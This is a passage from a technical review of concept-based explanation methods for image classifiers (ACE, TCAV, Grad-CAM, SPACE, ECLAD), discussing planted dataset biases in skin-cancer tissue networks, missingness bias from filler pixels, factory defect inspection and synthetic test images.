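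For comparison they used Guided Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap for a single tile. It starts from ordinary Grad-CAM, which gives each filter $k$ a weight and adds up the weighted grids:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the class score, $A^k$ is the filter's grid of activations and $Z$ is the number of positions in it. The weight is the average gradient over the grid, and ReLU sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map $L$ is coarse, so Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by a finer gradient map with a value for each pixel. The experiments follow *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues, 2020), which looked for similar biases with another kind of heatmap.

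After Sauter and colleagues evened out the colours of the two collections, a first network, with no planted bias, separated melanoma from the other cancers with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 94.3%. ACE returned one concept for each class. Both showed cell nuclei of about the same size, shape and colour, and the visible difference was in the surrounding tissue. The nuclei were already a reason for caution, because the cells resembled immune cells that can gather around either type of cancer. The heatmaps highlighted nuclei but did not make the difference in the surrounding tissue obvious.

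### Biases that appeared in the clusters

To plant a class-correlated bias, Sauter and colleagues drew a small red square in the upper left corner of every tile with intra-epidermal carcinoma. The network then classified every test tile correctly. ACE returned a cluster in which every segment contained the red square, which anyone can see is not tissue. In practice, dirt on the glass could have the same effect if most slides of one class came from one institute.

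Four concepts had a TCAV score of 1.0 for cancer, so the score alone did not identify the square, and someone still had to look through the clusters. Grad-CAM also highlighted the square, but the guided version highlighted cells all over the tile too, which could mislead a reader.

For the measurement bias, all melanoma tiles came from one collection and all other tiles from the other, this time without colour correction. Accuracy was again 100%. ACE returned one significant concept, whose segments shared their staining but not a particular cell shape or texture. Staining is easy to overlook without other slides for comparison, so Sauter and colleagues listed the origin of every segment and found that all came from the melanoma collection. They also compared the segments with Queensland tiles, which were brighter and varied less in colour. The heatmaps highlighted the lower edge of the tile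 for both classes, which suggested a fault but did not help identify it.

Tracing the segments to that collection is weak evidence of bias, because every melanoma tile came from it and a cluster of genuine melanoma features would have traced back to it too. The check is more informative when a class includes tiles from several laboratories and a cluster comes from only one of them. The first network provides better evidence here, because its accuracy was lower once the colours matched. A more direct test would be to recolour melanoma tiles to look like Queensland slides and see whether the network's classification changes.

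### Biases that appeared only in the scores

The other two biases left no odd object in the clusters. To create the class sampling ratio bias, Sauter and colleagues halved the probability of drawing a tumour tile from the squamous cell carcinoma slides, so healthy tiles outnumbered tumour tiles by about two to one. To create the sampling bias, they left out basal cell carcinoma slides that contained reticular dermis, a deep layer of skin rich in collagen fibres, so the network had few examples of this healthy tissue.

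In both cases, the evidence was a shift in the class that the significant concepts supported.

| Training data | Concepts for "cancerous" | Concepts for "non-cancerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Squamous cell carcinoma, normal ratio | All | None |
| Squamous cell carcinoma, fewer tumour tiles | 1 | 4 |
| Basal cell carcinoma, all tissue types | 4 | 1 |
| Basal cell carcinoma, no reticular dermis | 1 | 5 |

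The squamous cell concepts looked much the same with and without the bias. The network seemed to have learned the same patterns but linked them to the wrong class. In the basal cell experiment, some of the new concepts showed collagen from the reticular dermis, which the network treated as evidence against cancer.

Sauter and colleagues consider this shift a defect because pathologists diagnose squamous cell carcinoma from features that indicate cancer. Healthy tissue in one part of a tile does not rule out a tumour in another, so "non-cancerous" should mean only that the signs of cancer are absent. This reasoning is medically sound, but a two-class network need not work this way, since anything that lowers its probability of "cancerous" raises its probability of "non-cancerous". The unbiased basal cell network also had one concept for healthy tissue. The number of concepts found for each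 class also depends on how many clusters the analyst requests.

Besides the clusters, a pathologist would therefore need to know which class each one supports and how the diagnosis works, and would ideally have an unbiased network for comparison. Even then, the two biases gave such similar charts that Sauter and colleagues could not have told them apart without knowing what they had planted. They judge that ACE can detect both biases but may mislead, and they rate Guided Grad-CAM the same. Its heatmaps were quite informative for the missing dermis, because they showed the biased network responding to healthy tissue that the unbiased one ignored.

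The effect of the sampling ratio is also uncertain because the test set was tiny. A sixth of the 60 squamous cell slides were set aside for testing, and the published scores exactly match a test set of ten tiles, six cancerous and four healthy. If so, the unbiased network classified eight correctly and the biased one seven, which lowered balanced accuracy from 75.0% to 70.8%. Sauter and colleagues could produce the bias only by switching off a correction for unequal classes and limiting training to 100 passes through the data, because with longer training the network learned to tell the classes apart anyway.

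### Why a bias tied to position disappears

Hägele and colleagues had planted one bias that Sauter and colleagues left out. In it, the label depended only on the tissue in the centre of each tile, so a tile with a tumour near its edge could count as healthy. A heatmap can reveal this bias because the highlighted area stays in the centre from tile to tile.

ACE shows cropped segments, so a piece of tumour from the centre looks like a piece from the edge, and the user cannot see that only one of them affected the answer. The red square was also always in the same corner, but the user could recognise it by its colour. Its cluster showed that the network responded to red squares, but not that it responded to the corner.

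Showing each segment's outline on the full tile would restore some of this information. The clusters would also have to keep position in some form, as VRX's graphs do, but Sauter and colleagues had good reason to remove it.

### Segments that clustered by location

When they first clustered the activations of a convolutional layer, the clusters made no sense because ACE had grouped segments by their position in the tile. The last convolutional stage of their network outputs a 32 × 32 grid for each of 64 filters, or 65,536 numbers. Each number corresponds to a position in the tile, so two similar groups of cells in opposite corners have activations that are far apart. Two unrelated pieces of tissue in the same corner may end up closer together, because the rest of both images is flat grey.

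The original ACE largely avoids this because it enlarges every segment to fill the frame. Keeping the cells at their true size brought the problem back. Sauter and colleagues solved it by using the fully connected layer near the output, where every number depends on the whole tile. Their network takes the maximum of each filter's grid before this layer, which discards position and leaves only 16 numbers. They noticed no disadvantage. But so few numbers, one step before the output, may keep little beyond what separates the two classes, so patterns that look different to a pathologist could share a cluster.

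### When grey filler looked like cancer

The filler caused a more serious failure. Sauter and colleagues first used the same grey as ACE (a value of about 117), but the concepts were random or meaningless, and some TCAV scores favoured the wrong class. When they applied Guided Grad-CAM to the cut-out segments, it highlighted the outline drawn by SLIC, because the network was using the shape of the cut as evidence of cancer.

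Each tile is split into 15 to 80 segments, which are not enlarged, so grey fills about 93% to 99% of each input. The network's training images contained no flat grey areas. This grey corresponds to zero in ACE's original network, but Sauter and colleagues scaled their inputs from 0 to 1, so it became about 0.46, an ordinary input value.

They fixed this with random cutout, which covers a randomly placed part of each training image with grey (value 127). The grey areas appear in both classes, so they don't help the network tell the classes apart. Both problems disappeared, although Sauter and colleagues give no figures for the improvement. Cutout is also a common way to reduce overfitting, so it may improve the classifier itself.

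However, this remedy works only for someone who can train the network. A hospital that wants to inspect a finished product would have to retrain it and would then be explaining a different network. Sauter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for a remedy that works on finished models. HU-MCD, a method from 2025, is meant to do this by masking the surroundings inside the network.

The problem also occurs outside skin tissue. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) identifies the filler value as a source of bias in ACE on ImageNet classes such as churches and garbage trucks.

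### Missingness bias

More generally, a CNN needs pixel values even for the hidden parts of an image, and it responds to those values too. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion missingness bias. They blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded how the predictions of a ResNet-50 changed. Whatever the photograph showed, the network increasingly predicted "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton", labels that fit the pattern of black squares fairly well. With a quarter of the picture hidden, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original content. Hiding the least important regions first also changed the predictions quickly.

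Several of their further tests are close to ACE's conditions. The bias also appeared with Inception-V3, with SLIC superpixels instead of squares, and with the dataset's average colour instead of black. Filling the hidden regions with random colours worked no better. Blurring them reduced the bias, but a blurred region still reveals some of what it contained.

Retraining with half of the squares blacked out largely removed the effect, which supports Sauter and colleagues' choice of cutout. Another way to avoid the effect is to use a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of separate patches. Jain and colleagues deleted the patches they wanted to hide, and the predictions stayed the same, or at least related to the picture, even with large parts missing.

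Missingness bias also weakens the tests used to compare explanations. Jain and colleagues created LIME explanations using eight different filler colours for the hidden regions. For the ResNet-50, explanations of the same picture made with different colours agreed hardly more than random ones would. Removing the regions that LIME rated most important changed the predictions about as fast as removing regions at random. After retraining, LIME's choices beat random ones. The deletion and insertion tests for ACE, CONE-SHAP and EAC also hide parts of images from networks without such training, so some of the measured effect could come from the filler. Comparing each result with a random order helps, but Jain and colleagues' results show that the bias can hide real differences.

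In medicine, the distortion can favour one diagnosis. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan that a network correctly classified as "tumor". Blacking out areas away from the tumour changed the classification to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. The network was a vision transformer, so that architecture does not prevent the bias if the hidden patches stay in the input as black squares.

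They propose a correction that leaves the network unchanged. If $z$ is the list of class scores for a partly hidden image, the corrected scores are

$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

The correction fits the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected answer for the hidden version matches the network's answer for the full image. With two classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only six numbers in total. In their tests on medical data, the correction often reduced the bias more than retraining did, though retraining did better on the brain scans.

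The method could help with scores computed by hiding image regions, such as those of CONE-SHAP. It would not repair ACE's clusters, because it changes only the final class scores, and ACE groups segments by their activations at an earlier layer. If the grey outline has made two segments' activations similar at that layer, correcting the class scores will not separate them.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) advises against filling any part of a tissue image with a solid colour. It recommends blurring the region, filling it with neighbouring tissue or varying its stain. These options suit tests that hide one region of a tile, but they are harder to apply to ACE, where the filler surrounds a small segment. Filling 95% of a tile with realistic tissue would add new content for the network to respond to.

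### Choosing the number of clusters

Sauter and colleagues chose the number of clusters for each network by trial and error, lowering it when duplicate concepts appeared and raising it when unrelated patterns merged. They suggest that a completeness score like the one from Yeh and colleagues could guide the choice.

This procedure is reasonable for tidying up an explanation but less suitable for testing whether ACE can find a bias. The researchers knew which bias they had planted, so they could choose the number of clusters partly by whether that bias was easy to see. A pathologist checking an unfamiliar network would not know which bias to look for, and might choose a number that left the red squares mixed in with ordinary tissue.

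### How far the demonstration goes

Sauter and colleagues take their results as a refutation of other researchers' argument that class-level methods are unsuitable for discovering unknown biases. The experiments support a narrower claim, because although ACE received no description of the bias, the people reading its output knew what to look for. They judged the clusters by eye and did not ask pathologists who were unaware of the design to pick out the biased networks. That test would show how often people miss a real bias or see one in an unbiased network.

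The biases were also unusually strong. The red square was on every cancerous tile, and the two collections matched the two classes perfectly. A real shortcut might affect a tenth of the slides, and its segments could then be too few to form their own cluster. All the networks used one small architecture, and Sauter and colleagues say future research should vary the architecture and the strength of the bias. They describe their study as a first, weaker form of evaluation, which shows that a method can work in chosen situations but doesn't measure how well.

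The team, which included dermatologists, found some of its own results abstract and hard to read, although earlier papers had claimed that concepts would be more intuitive than heatmaps. The team recommends using concepts and heatmaps together.

### Newer medical studies

Recent studies of tissue slides still cluster activations but often avoid cut-out segments. In *Explaining Digital Pathology Models via Clustering Activations*, Bajger, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) pass whole tiles through a prostate cancer network, so no filler enters it, and group the positions in its last convolutional layer by their activations. They use non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each position as a mixture of a few patterns, and assign the position to the strongest one.

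A pathologist described the six resulting clusters. One showed chains of densely packed nuclei, another small round holes typical of carcinoma, and a third the edges of the tissue. Two pairs were near-duplicates. Predictions based on the strengths of the six patterns matched the network's own answer for 98.4% of tiles, while always answering "no cancer" would match about 84%. Tissue edges counted against cancer in this calculation. This could harmlessly reflect where tumours tend to lie, or the network could be using edges as a shortcut, but the correlation does not show which.

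In *CLEAR-HPV*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) cluster whole square tiles, which need no filler either. Their network predicts whether a head and neck tumour is linked to human papillomavirus. They describe each slide by the share of its tiles in each of ten clusters, and these ten numbers predict the virus about as well as the network's original 1,536. They also address two weak points of the skin cancer study. Results were similar with 5, 10 or 15 clusters, and they report consistent concepts in three collections with different staining and scanners. A cluster that reflected one laboratory's stain would be less likely to appear in all three.

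*Quantification-based explainable artificial intelligence for deep learning decisions* relies less on visual judgement. It combines a liver cancer network's activations with measured properties of the tissue, so a pathologist gets numbers as well as example images.

Such checks are still uncommon. Innani and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies of explanations in pathology and found that researchers mostly judge the explanations by eye and rarely test whether they hold up at another institution. They consider TCAV, including versions that discover concepts automatically, largely confined to research. Some evidence suggests that clinicians like explanations based on concepts. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes six studies with promising results, and in the largest, with 46 participants, clinicians found the explanations useful in 75%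 of cases. But that study used anatomical landmarks and image quality, which clinicians already know how to interpret, whereas they would have to work out what an unnamed cluster of tissue fragments represents.

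## Factory inspection: background clusters and lost scale

Sauter and colleagues kept their tissue segments at the original size because the size of a cell can indicate disease. Size also matters in factory inspection, where a network checks photographs of mass-produced parts for defects. The camera doesn't move, so a hole that looks twice as wide in the picture is twice as wide in the metal. A large hole may be meant for a bolt, while a tiny one, called a pinhole, is a casting fault.

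Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) argue in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* that ACE is badly suited to such images. They designed SPACE as an alternative and compared the two methods on images of cracked concrete, stained metal nuts, marked leather and cast metal parts.

### Enlarging a small defect

Suppose a photograph 900 pixels wide contains a pinhole 10 pixels across. If SLIC cuts the photograph into 200 superpixels, each is about 64 pixels wide. ACE enlarges the segment about 14 times to fill the frame, so the pinhole grows to about 140 pixels, which could be the size of a bolt hole in the original photograph. A network that has learned to tell the two apart by size may respond to the pinhole as if it were a bolt hole. Enlargement also blurs the pinhole's edge, because the added pixels are averages of their neighbours.

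This is less of a problem for ImageNet, whose photographs show objects at many distances. Ghorbani and colleagues note that their similarity measure works best with classifiers that tolerate changes in scale and aspect ratio. ACE ignores the aspect ratio when it enlarges a segment, so a long, narrow piece becomes wider relative to its length. A network trained on pictures from one fixed camera is unlikely to develop a tolerance for such changes.

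### Cutting along the crack

A crack in concrete is a thin dark line on a lighter surface. SLIC's borders follow changes in colour, so they tend to run along both sides of the line. One segment may then contain only the dark strip and the next only concrete, so neither includes the contrast that makes the line recognisable as a crack. The filler also adds a new edge where the segment ends. Scratches and bent edges have the same problem, since they too consist of a change in brightness.

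*FACE* (2025) makes a similar criticism of ACE for everyday photographs, where superpixels can fragment objects and add artefacts at their boundaries. In the paper's tests on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, ACE did substantially worse on concept insertion and deletion than three methods that factorise activations. Those methods also group and represent concepts differently, so the superpixels may not be the only cause.

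### Why plain surroundings form clusters

Segments showing small defects are also heavily outnumbered. If a crack crosses 12 of a picture's 80 superpixels, 50 such pictures contain 600 segments with part of a crack and 3,400 of plain concrete. Because k-means is designed to minimise the total distance between points and their centres, it may use many of its 25 centres to divide the plain concrete by small differences in brightness or grain. These background clusters are very coherent, since their segments look almost identical.

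ACE's frequency rules don't help here. They remove surroundings that appear in only a few pictures, such as Ghorbani and colleagues' example of grass in a single photograph of a police van. But factory pictures all share the same lighting, background and metal surface, so the rules keep them. ACE also uses only pictures of the class it is explaining, so it can't detect that plain concrete is just as common in pictures without cracks.

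A layer can represent things that have no effect on the network's final answer, so a background cluster is not evidence that the network uses the background. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *ICON decomposition* with two networks that classify skin lesions. They pasted the outline of a microscope lens into 40% of the melanoma pictures used to train one network and into none of the other network's training pictures. When they tested both networks on pictures with the outline, the early layers of both represented it. In the later layers, it remained prominent only in the network that had learned to associate it with melanoma.

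### Can TCAV separate findings from clutter?

A background cluster is a useful finding if the network relies on that background, and the developer may then need to collect new pictures. Otherwise, the cluster only makes the output harder to read. ACE uses the TCAV score to tell these cases apart.

Sometimes the score seems to do this well, as with the unimportant asphalt under police vans. In *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification*, the background behind healthy blueberry leaves scored low. The light purple background behind apple leaves with scab and the grey-brown one behind tomato leaves with spider mites scored high. For the classes that the network recognised worst, most of the top concepts were background. The researchers conclude that the network had learned to use the backgrounds, which is plausible because the background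 colours differed between classes. But they did not swap the backgrounds to see whether the predictions changed.

That check matters because TCAV can also give a high score to something the network doesn't use. *Best of both worlds* (2021) describes a network trained to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. The bars were red or green, and their colour had nothing to do with the label. The network classified every test picture correctly, yet colour passed TCAV's significance test in two of the three layers.

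A concept the network uses is even harder to separate from one it doesn't use when the two often appear together. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on pictures of simple shapes in which triangles were the only red objects. "Red" then received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though only the stripes and the shape determined the label. The network classified all 2,374 test pictures of striped triangles correctly, so it probably wasn't using colour. "Red" scored highly because its CAV had become similar to the CAV for triangles.

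Rane and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested the network trained without the lens. They pasted the lens into more and more of the melanoma pictures in the test data, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. Two importance scores based on CAVs stayed high throughout, although the network could not have learned to rely on the lens. Their method, ICON, attributed less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers to the lens. ICON analyzes all the concepts and the class label together, and attributes to each concept only the variation in the activations that a stronger concept doesn't already explain.

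This matters for ACE because every segment in a cluster comes from pictures of the class, so ACE only sees backgrounds that appear with that class. ICON needs pictures with concept labels, so it can't replace ACE, but ACE's clusters could in principle supply the list of concepts to label. In a factory, a more direct test is to photograph the same defective part on a different surface.

### How SPACE prepares the image

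SPACE cuts each picture into a grid of equal squares, so the borders don't follow cracks or other edges. A 6 × 6 grid divides a picture 210 pixels wide into 36 squares of 35 × 35 pixels. SPACE then uses a Grad-CAM heatmap to score each square:

$$\psi=\frac{\text{sum of the heatmap values in the square}}{\text{number of pixels in the square with a value above zero}}$$

A square scores 0.8 if 50 of its pixels have a value of 0.8 and the rest are zero. A square with 1,000 pixels at 0.3 scores only 0.3, although its total is much higher. The formula therefore favours small areas of high importance, such as a pinhole. SPACE keeps the top 10% of squares, about four per picture in this example, which removes most plain surroundings before clustering begins. Like the heatmap step in VRX, this can also hide backgrounds with a weak influence.

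SPACE fills the network's input by tiling each remaining square, so 36 copies of the 35-pixel square make up a new picture 210 pixels wide. The crack keeps its true width, and the picture needs no filler. As long as the square is larger than the area a filter needs to detect the feature, the filter should respond to each copy much as it did to the original.

The tiled image is still unusual, though, because no real part has 36 identical pinholes in neat rows. Tiling also creates seams where the copies meet. Posada-Moreno and colleagues advise against using SPACE if the dataset already contains features that resemble these seams, but they expect this to be rare in quality control. Concrete cracks may be closer to an exception than they suggest, since cracks and seams are both thin lines, although seams are much straighter.

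SPACE also changes the random examples used to compute each CAV. ACE compares enlarged segments with whole random pictures, so the CAV may partly capture the enlargement instead of the concept. SPACE takes random squares from the other classes and tiles them the same way, so both groups have seams and repetition. This correction is sensible, and ACE could adopt it without giving up superpixels.

With only two classes, however, all the random squares come from the opposite class. For concrete, the CAV then points from plain concrete towards cracks. This is almost the distinction the network was trained to make, so a high TCAV score for cracks is expected.

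### OPTICS and k-means

SPACE reduces each tiled picture's activations to 30 numbers with PCA, then groups the pictures with OPTICS (ordering points to identify the clustering structure), a 1999 algorithm that looks for dense regions. OPTICS starts at one point and keeps moving to the unvisited point that is easiest to reach from those already visited, recording the distance each time.

Take ten points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 30, 34, 38 and 80. In the simplest version, each point's recorded distance is the gap to the nearest point already visited.

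| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 30 | 34 | 38 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | start | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 23 | 4 | 4 | 42 |

Runs of similar small distances indicate clusters, and a jump indicates a gap. The table shows two tight clusters (0 to 2 and 5 to 7), a looser one (30 to 38) and a stray point at 80, which OPTICS can leave unassigned. In practice, OPTICS also accounts for how crowded each point's neighbourhood is, so one or two stray points don't link separate clusters.

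When k-means is set to find three clusters, its best solution for these points merges the two tight clusters and gives the stray point its own cluster. OPTICS finds the number of clusters from the data, although its settings for minimum cluster size and jump size also affect the result.

OPTICS compares distances locally, so it can find both tight and loose clusters. DBSCAN, which Ghorbani and colleagues tried for ACE, uses one distance limit for all points. Here a limit below 4 would break up the loose cluster, while a limit of 4 or more would merge the two tight ones.

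**Shape.** K-means works best when clusters are round and similar in size. OPTICS moves from neighbour to neighbour, so it can follow a long or curved cluster. This could help if, for example, the activations change gradually as a crack widens.

These are good reasons to try OPTICS when most segments show background. But they do not establish that OPTICS caused SPACE's better results, because Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared only the two complete methods. Keeping the top 10% of squares would probably improve k-means as well.

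### Results for concrete, nuts and leather

For the main comparison, Posada-Moreno and colleagues trained three architectures (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121) with ten random seeds each. The concrete dataset has 20,000 pictures with cracks and 20,000 without. The metal-nut dataset has five classes. The class they explained is nuts with red, blue or black marks, and it has only 22 pictures. Nearly all the networks classified at least 99% of test pictures correctly.

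The researchers ran ACE with 15, 50, 80 or 200 superpixels per image, and with its usual combination of 15, 50 and 80. They ran SPACE with several grid sizes. They then labelled each concept "aligned" if it showed the defect that defines the class. The table gives the average percentage of aligned concepts.

| Method | Cracks, DenseNet | Cracks, ResNet | Cracks, VGG | Nuts, DenseNet | Nuts, ResNet | Nuts, VGG |
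|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, 15 superpixels | 24 | 59 | 79 | 2 | 15 | 11 |
| ACE, 50 | 33 | 52 | 78 | 15 | 12 | 16 |
| ACE, 80 | 29 | 42 | 60 | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| ACE, 200 | 14 | 14 | 23 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| ACE, 15, 50 and 80 combined | 45 | 63 | 83 | 36 | 23 | 37 |
| SPACE, 5 × 5 grid | 94 | 89 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SPACE, 8 × 8 grid | 96 | 88 | 87 | 43 | 70 | 65 |

SPACE has the higher percentage in every column. For the nuts, Posada-Moreno and colleagues write that ACE's best setting returned about ten concepts, half of them meaningful, but the share in their detailed results is 23% to 37%.

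Scoring by percentage favours a method that returns very few concepts. On the nuts, SPACE with a 5 × 5 grid returned exactly one concept per run. ACE's combined setting returned 2.4 to 3.8 aligned concepts on average, along with six to eight others. ACE therefore usually found the coloured marks, but a user would have to pick them out of a longer list. SPACE's single concept may also be too few for marks in three colours.

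Both methods had difficulty with the leather pictures, where the defect is a small red mark. At most 15% of ACE's concepts were aligned at any setting. SPACE's share ranged from 13% to 100%, but with ResNet-18 it averaged less than one aligned concept per run, so some runs found no concept that matched the mark.

The labels are a further limitation. The researchers judged concepts from both their own method and its rival, and they could tell which method had produced each one because tiled squares look very different from superpixels on grey. A concept also counts as "aligned" if it matches the intended task, whether or not the network uses it. If a network relied on the surface behind the nuts, a concept showing that surface would correctly describe the network but count against the method. Tests on synthetic images with known features, such as those for the later method ECLAD, partly avoid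 this problem.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues also changed ACE for these experiments. They added PCA before k-means and took activations from the dense layer just before the softmax (the step that turns class scores into probabilities). SPACE uses the same steps, which makes the comparison more even, but the results may not apply to ACE with its usual late convolutional layer.

### Crack concepts with scores near zero

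For the concrete pictures, the researchers ran ACE three times on a VGG-16 network, with 15, 50 and 200 superpixels. Of the concepts it found, 80% showed normal concrete and 20% showed cracks. The highest TCAV score was 0.61, and almost half of the concepts scored 0.0. SPACE returned a single concept in each of two runs, and both concepts showed cracks and scored 1.0.

A score of 0.0 for plain concrete is reasonable in a two-class network, where plain concrete counts against "cracked". More seriously, most of ACE's crack concepts also scored close to zero, so TCAV could not separate the defect from the background. Posada-Moreno and colleagues blame the superpixels, the filler and the enlargement. That explanation fits the results, but the team did not change these factors one at a time.

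The choice of layer may explain why so many scores are exactly 0.0 or 1.0. *E-TCAV* (2026) proves that the TCAV score loses most of its meaning when only a linear step separates the layer from the class score. In that case the class score is

$$h_k(a)=w_k\cdot a+b_k$$

where $a$ is the list of activations, $w_k$ contains one fixed weight per activation and $b_k$ is a constant. The gradient is $w_k$ for every picture, so the sensitivity $w_k\cdot v_C$ is the same for every picture too. For any one CAV, either all pictures of the class have a positive sensitivity or none do, and the score must be 1 or 0. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) reports the same effect in the last layers of two common CNNs.

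The layer used in the SPACE study appears to be of this kind. If it is, an average score of 0.61 means that the CAV pointed towards the class in 61% of the repetitions, not that the concept raised the score of 61% of the pictures. SPACE's 1.0 would mean only that the CAV pointed towards the class in every repetition. A slight change in the CAV's direction could also move the score for the whole class from 0 to 1. More generally, *α-TCAV* (2026) attributes large differences between runs to this yes-or-no counting.

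### Metal parts from two moulds

The last dataset came from a real inspection project with Deevio, a company where one of the researchers worked. It contained 141 pictures of cast parts with defects, mostly pinholes, and 139 of parts without defects. The network classified every test picture correctly.

SPACE found concepts showing pinholes, and they were among the two highest-scoring in both runs. It also found a yellow line along an edge of the part and letters on its back, neither of which is a defect. An expert told the researchers that the defective parts had come from a different mould, with slightly different edges and identifying letters. The network could therefore recognise the mould instead of the fault, and might then miss a pinhole in a part from the "good" mould. The perfect test result did not reveal this because the test pictures came from the same two moulds.

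A background filter must keep findings like this one, and here the Grad-CAM step did. The TCAV scores and the expert's explanation are good but indirect evidence that the network used the mould. The researchers do not report a test on defective parts from the other mould.

ACE also returned large, high-scoring segments that contained the yellow line, so it revealed part of the problem. But none of its concepts specifically showed pinholes. A user might have concluded that the network ignored the real defect, whereas SPACE's results suggest that it used both the pinholes and the line.

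### How far the settings change ACE's output

In the crack results, ACE's output depended heavily on the segment count and the network. For VGG-16, the share of aligned concepts fell from 79% with 15 superpixels to 23% with 200. Smaller segments need more enlargement, and a larger proportion of them show only concrete. With ACE's combined setting, the share of aligned concepts ranged from 45% to 83% across three architectures that were almost equally accurate.

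Other SLIC settings may have a similar effect. Across all ten seeds, about 57% of ACE's concepts for VGG-16 showed cracks at 15, 50 and 200 superpixels taken together, compared with 20% in the three example runs. The example runs used stronger smoothing and more compact superpixels, and one had fewer clusters. Any of these could explain the difference, or the example network could have been unusual. The often-repeated contrast between the 80% of ACE's example concepts that showed normal concrete and SPACE's perfect score therefore overstates the typical gap. On the nuts, example runs with 15 and 200 superpixels found the red marks, but a run with 50 did not.

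The study used ten seeds, but its detailed results are averages, so they don't show how much the output changes from one seed to the next. *FastCAV* includes a limited comparison of the scoring step, running ACE with two ways of computing CAVs. The average scores for the most important concepts were similar, 0.78 and 0.73, but the spread over repeated runs of TCAV differed clearly. The choice of layer can even reverse a result. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues found that in 14% of the combinations of concept and class they tested, at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result from the rest on whether the concept helped or hurt the class.

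The clustering step may be more stable than these figures suggest. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) repeatedly extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured how much the resulting directions changed. Lower scores mean more stable directions, and k-means scored 0.04 to 0.08, non-negative matrix factorisation 0.14 to 0.17, and PCA 0.38 to 0.43. But they clustered without ACE's segmentation and used far more than 50 pictures. They also kept the number of clusters fixed, so they did not test the effect of choosing 10 instead of 25.

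Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026), in *CENDRe*, address that choice for networks that classify signals over time, such as vibrations from machine bearings. They argue that a preset number of concepts biases the explanation. Their method first uses k-means to make many more small clusters than it needs, then merges similar ones. It chooses the final number with the silhouette score, which for each point is

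$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. A point with $a=2$ and $b=8$ scores 0.75, while a point midway between two clusters scores about 0. The method keeps the number of clusters with the highest average. Holzapfel and colleagues report that the results depend much less on the initial number of small clusters than on a preset number of concepts. The same procedure might merge ACE's many versions of plain concrete, but it would still return plain concrete as a concept.

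## Synthetic images with known features: the ECLAD tests

The SPACE experiments relied on people judging concepts by eye, because photographs don't come with a record of which features a network uses. In *ECLAD*, Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022) therefore generated their own images, choosing the features that decide the label and recording the exact pixels of each one.

They used these images to compare ACE and ConceptSHAP with their new method, ECLAD (Extracting Concepts with Local Aggregated Descriptors), which clusters individual pixels instead of segments.

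### Six sets of letters

Each set contains 200 images per class, each 224 × 224 pixels. A program places letters and symbols on a background and fills them with a plain colour or a photographed texture such as cork. The irrelevant elements appear equally often in both classes.

| Set | What decides the label | Irrelevant elements | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | A cork-textured A or a green B | Plus sign, background | The simplest case |
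| ABplus | A foil-textured A or a green B | Several coloured symbols, background | Many distractions |
| Big-Small | A blue B, 100 or 40 pixels high | Plus sign, background | Size |
| CO | A C or an O with the same texture | Plus sign, background | A feature defined by a missing part |
| colorGB | Whether one letter is blue or green | A second, green letter in some images, plus sign, background | Colour instead of shape |
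| isA | A blue A or another blue letter from B to H | Grey background | One letter against seven |

### A descriptor for every pixel

ECLAD passes the whole image through the network, so it needs no cut-out segments, enlargement or filler. It then collects activations from several layers. In a ResNet-34, the four chosen layers produce grids that are 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions wide, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters. ECLAD enlarges every grid to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring values, then stacks the results:

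$$d_x=\big[U(f_{l_1}(x)),\;U(f_{l_2}(x)),\;U(f_{l_3}(x)),\;U(f_{l_4}(x))\big]$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ for image $x$, and $U$ is the enlargement. Each pixel has a list of 64 + 128 + 256 + 512 = 960 numbers, called its local aggregated descriptor. The early layers contribute fine detail, and the late ones information about the surrounding area.

The 400 images of a two-class set contain about 20 million pixels. ECLAD groups them with minibatch k-means, a version of k-means that updates the cluster centres from a few images at a time, in this case two. By default, it forms ten clusters for the whole dataset, and each centre represents a concept. To find the concepts in a new image, ECLAD assigns every pixel to the nearest centre. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar descriptors, so most clusters form compact regions, although the method doesn't require this. The descriptors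 contain no coordinates, so a plus sign has much the same descriptor wherever it appears. This avoids the problem in the skin cancer study, where segments clustered by their location.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested these choices of layers on ABplus with a DenseNet-121. A single early layer produced clusters of edges. A single late layer missed the plus sign and the asterisk, and its regions spread beyond the letters because each position in a late layer responds to a large area of the image. Clusters from two or three layers still mixed the letter A with the symbol X, but using four layers separated them.

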